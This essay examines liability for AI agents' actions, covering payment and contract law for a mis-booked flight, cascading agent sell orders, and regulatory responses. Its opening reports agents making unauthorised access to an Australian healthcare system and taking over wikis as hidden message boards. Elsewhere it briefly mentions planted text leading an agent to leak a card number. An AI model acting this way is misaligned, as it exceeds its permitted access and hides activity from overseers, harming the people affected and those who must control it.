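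Attribution was never in dispute, because OpenAI named itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Kwon said staff could now immediately stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

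OpenAI has explained itself, though largely when it chose to. An apology and an uncomfortable hearing are consequences of a kind, but not legal penalties. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

An earlier episode shows the weakness of relying on companies to come forward. In September, after a news report about a German wiki site, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over that wiki and others and used them as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

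### A ticket for the wrong week

Suppose Ana asks for a flight to Lisbon in the first week of March and leaves the agent to buy it. The agent misreads the dates and pays 370 euros for a non-refundable ticket for the second week. Everyone involved is honest and identified, and the price is within her limit. She could try to recover the money from her bank, the airline or the agent's operator.

Ana's bank is the least promising candidate. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Ana consented to a payment of up to 400 euros, and the directive protects her against payments she didn't authorise, not against bad purchases.

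Ana has a better claim if the agent pays 520 euros. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the bank can't show authorisation, it must normally refund Ana by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone stole or misused her card, and all of it if she was grossly negligent. A bank might argue that giving card details to an agent was negligent, particularly if its terms forbid sharing them.

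The mandate's legal effect depends on the bank's terms. Because PSD2 lets the bank and the customer agree on the form of consent, a bank could treat Ana's signed limit as the definition of what she authorised. If its terms don't mention mandates, her limit is only evidence of what she authorised. PSD2 also lets customers reclaim a card payment within eight weeks if they did not approve the exact amount in advance and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help Ana if a merchant's text had inflated her mandate to 520 euros before she approved it. The EU agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, but PSD2 still applies for now.

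American law would probably leave Ana with the loss. A debit card transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without authority. But a customer who gives someone her card is liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. For credit cards, the law caps a customer's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars, but the cap does not apply to use by someone she authorised to use the card. A court could treat the agent as a person to whom Ana gave access or, following the Ninth Circuit, as a tool she used to make the payment herself. She would have a stronger case if planted text had caused the agent to send her card number to a thief.

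Card networks have their own procedure, the chargeback, in which Ana's bank takes the money back from the airline's bank. Customers usually have about 120 days to file a dispute. Visa and Mastercard accept disputes over payments the cardholder did not authorise and over services that did not match their description. The wrong-week ticket fits neither category, because Ana sent the agent and the airline sold the flight it advertised. If she told her bank she knew nothing about the purchase, she would be making a false claim.

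The chargeback rules also create a problem for the airline. If Ana confirmed the payment through 3-D Secure, the loss from a fraud claim usually moves from the airline to her bank. If she didn't, Visa lets the airline contest the claim by pointing to two payments on the same card, made 120 to 365 days earlier, that she did not dispute. At least two details of those payments must match the disputed one, including either the network address or the device.

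If Ana used to book from her laptop, an agent in a data centre will match neither the IP address nor the device ID from her earlier purchases. The airline could then lose this defence against a false claim, even though Ana's airline account hasn't changed. After a year of purchases through the agent's operator, the IP address might match, but it would also match for the operator's other customers. An account-specific agent ID or a mandate would be better evidence than an IP address or device ID, if Visa's rules gave it the same weight.

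Ana's claim against the airline depends on contract law. In a 2012 case on automated flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the person using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. That case concerned an airline's software, but the same reasoning would make a booking by Ana's agent her own. German law may let her cancel a contract she made by mistake, though she would have to compensate the airline for relying on it. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases does not cover flights.

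The operator made the error, and EU consumer law gives Ana some help. A digital service has to do what its supplier promised, and for a continuing service the supplier generally has to prove that it did. She might get a partial refund of her subscription. Whether she also gets 370 euros depends on national rules about damages and on how much liability the operator's terms can validly exclude. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but do not cover purely financial losses like hers.

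Even if the protocols established every fact about this purchase, Ana might still pay for a mistake that wasn't hers. An operator could protect customers better than the law does by promising to reimburse them when the agent's log contradicts their instructions. The records would make this promise cheap to administer, since the operator could compare the dates Ana gave with the dates on the ticket.

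### Four thousand obedient agents

Sometimes there may be nobody to blame. Suppose thousands of people each own 100 shares in an airline and tell their agents to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each person picks a different level. Every agent signs its order, the broker knows its owner, and a valid mandate covers the sale.

Let *ρ* be the number of agents whose levels lie within each euro below the current price, and let *δ* be the amount by which one sale lowers the price. If bad news causes an initial fall of Δ euros, *ρ*Δ agents sell. Their sales push the price down by another *ρδ*Δ, which triggers further sales. The total fall is

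Δ(1 + *ρδ* + (*ρδ*)² + …) = Δ / (1 − *ρδ*), if *ρδ* < 1.

With 800 agents per euro, and each sale lowering the price by 0.1 cents, *ρδ* is 0.8. An initial fall of one euro grows to five euros, by which point 4,000 agents have sold. With 1,000 agents per euro, *ρδ* reaches 1, and the price keeps falling until the agents run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

An investigator could trace every sale to an agent, its owner and her instruction. But each owner was entitled to sell her shares, and if any one of them had kept hers, the price would have been practically the same. No rule makes an owner responsible for the other 3,999. Courts have sometimes divided liability among many companies. California's Supreme Court did so in 1980 with manufacturers of a harmful, defective drug, when a victim could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. This case differs because every sale can be traced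 to its owner and no individual sale was wrongful.

The operator is a more plausible candidate if one company's agents made most of the sales. It could have noticed its customers' instructions piling up, and could have spread the orders out. If the agents came from twenty operators, none of them would have seen the whole pattern. An ID that names the underlying model might still reveal a common cause, for example if the same model had recommended similar selling levels to everyone.

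Financial regulators have faced a version of this problem. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one investor's large automated sale and other programs' reactions to it. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation that they said had contributed to the plunge. The Securities and Exchange Commission later ordered a single record of orders across US share and options markets, which makes such investigations easier.

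Regulators also put duties on parties that can stop a cascade, whether or not they caused it. EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, and investment firms that trade by algorithm must have controls that keep their systems from disrupting the market. An exchange that fails to halt trading when it should can be held responsible for that failure, even if no culprit can be found among the 4,000.

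### What public bodies have done

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started two relevant projects in February 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to identify agents and to authorise and log their actions, and invited comments until 2 April.

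The concept paper is mainly about agents that organisations run on their own systems, so it helps an airline manage its own agents more than it helps the airline deal with Ana's assistant. NIST's guidance is also voluntary. It can improve tracing and records, and a company that ignores it may find it harder to defend against a negligence claim, but NIST can't decide who owes Ana 370 euros.

A few laws already require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers whose AI systems interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

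Both laws protect people, not website servers. The AI Act may require disclosure if Ana's agent chats with a human clerk at the airline, but the act's duty to inform people does not seem to apply if the agent fills in the airline's booking form. Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a general law in force that makes an agent identify itself to a website. For now, that duty comes mostly from contracts, such as Amazon's conditions of use, which bind only the parties to them.

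Komaitis and Chowdhury argue more broadly that the separate standards for identity, delegation, authorization and communication between agents are starting to form an "authority layer" for the internet, which determines how authority moves between people and machines. They want engineers and policymakers to build this layer around verifiable human delegation. They say people should be able to see when they have delegated authority, give meaningful permissions, trace what agents did, withdraw that authority, and change agents without losing access to the services they use.

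Most of these aims concern tracing and records, where the protocols are strongest. Withdrawing authority is harder because current systems are poor at cancelling permissions that an agent has already passed on. Komaitis and Chowdhury consider the technical work difficult but possible. They think the procedural questions are harder, including who decides how to divide responsibility when the companies negotiating the standards are so powerful. A standards body could require every agent to carry Ana's travel dates in a signed record, but only a legislature, or a contract that she had some power to influence, could make the operator pay when the agent ignored them.
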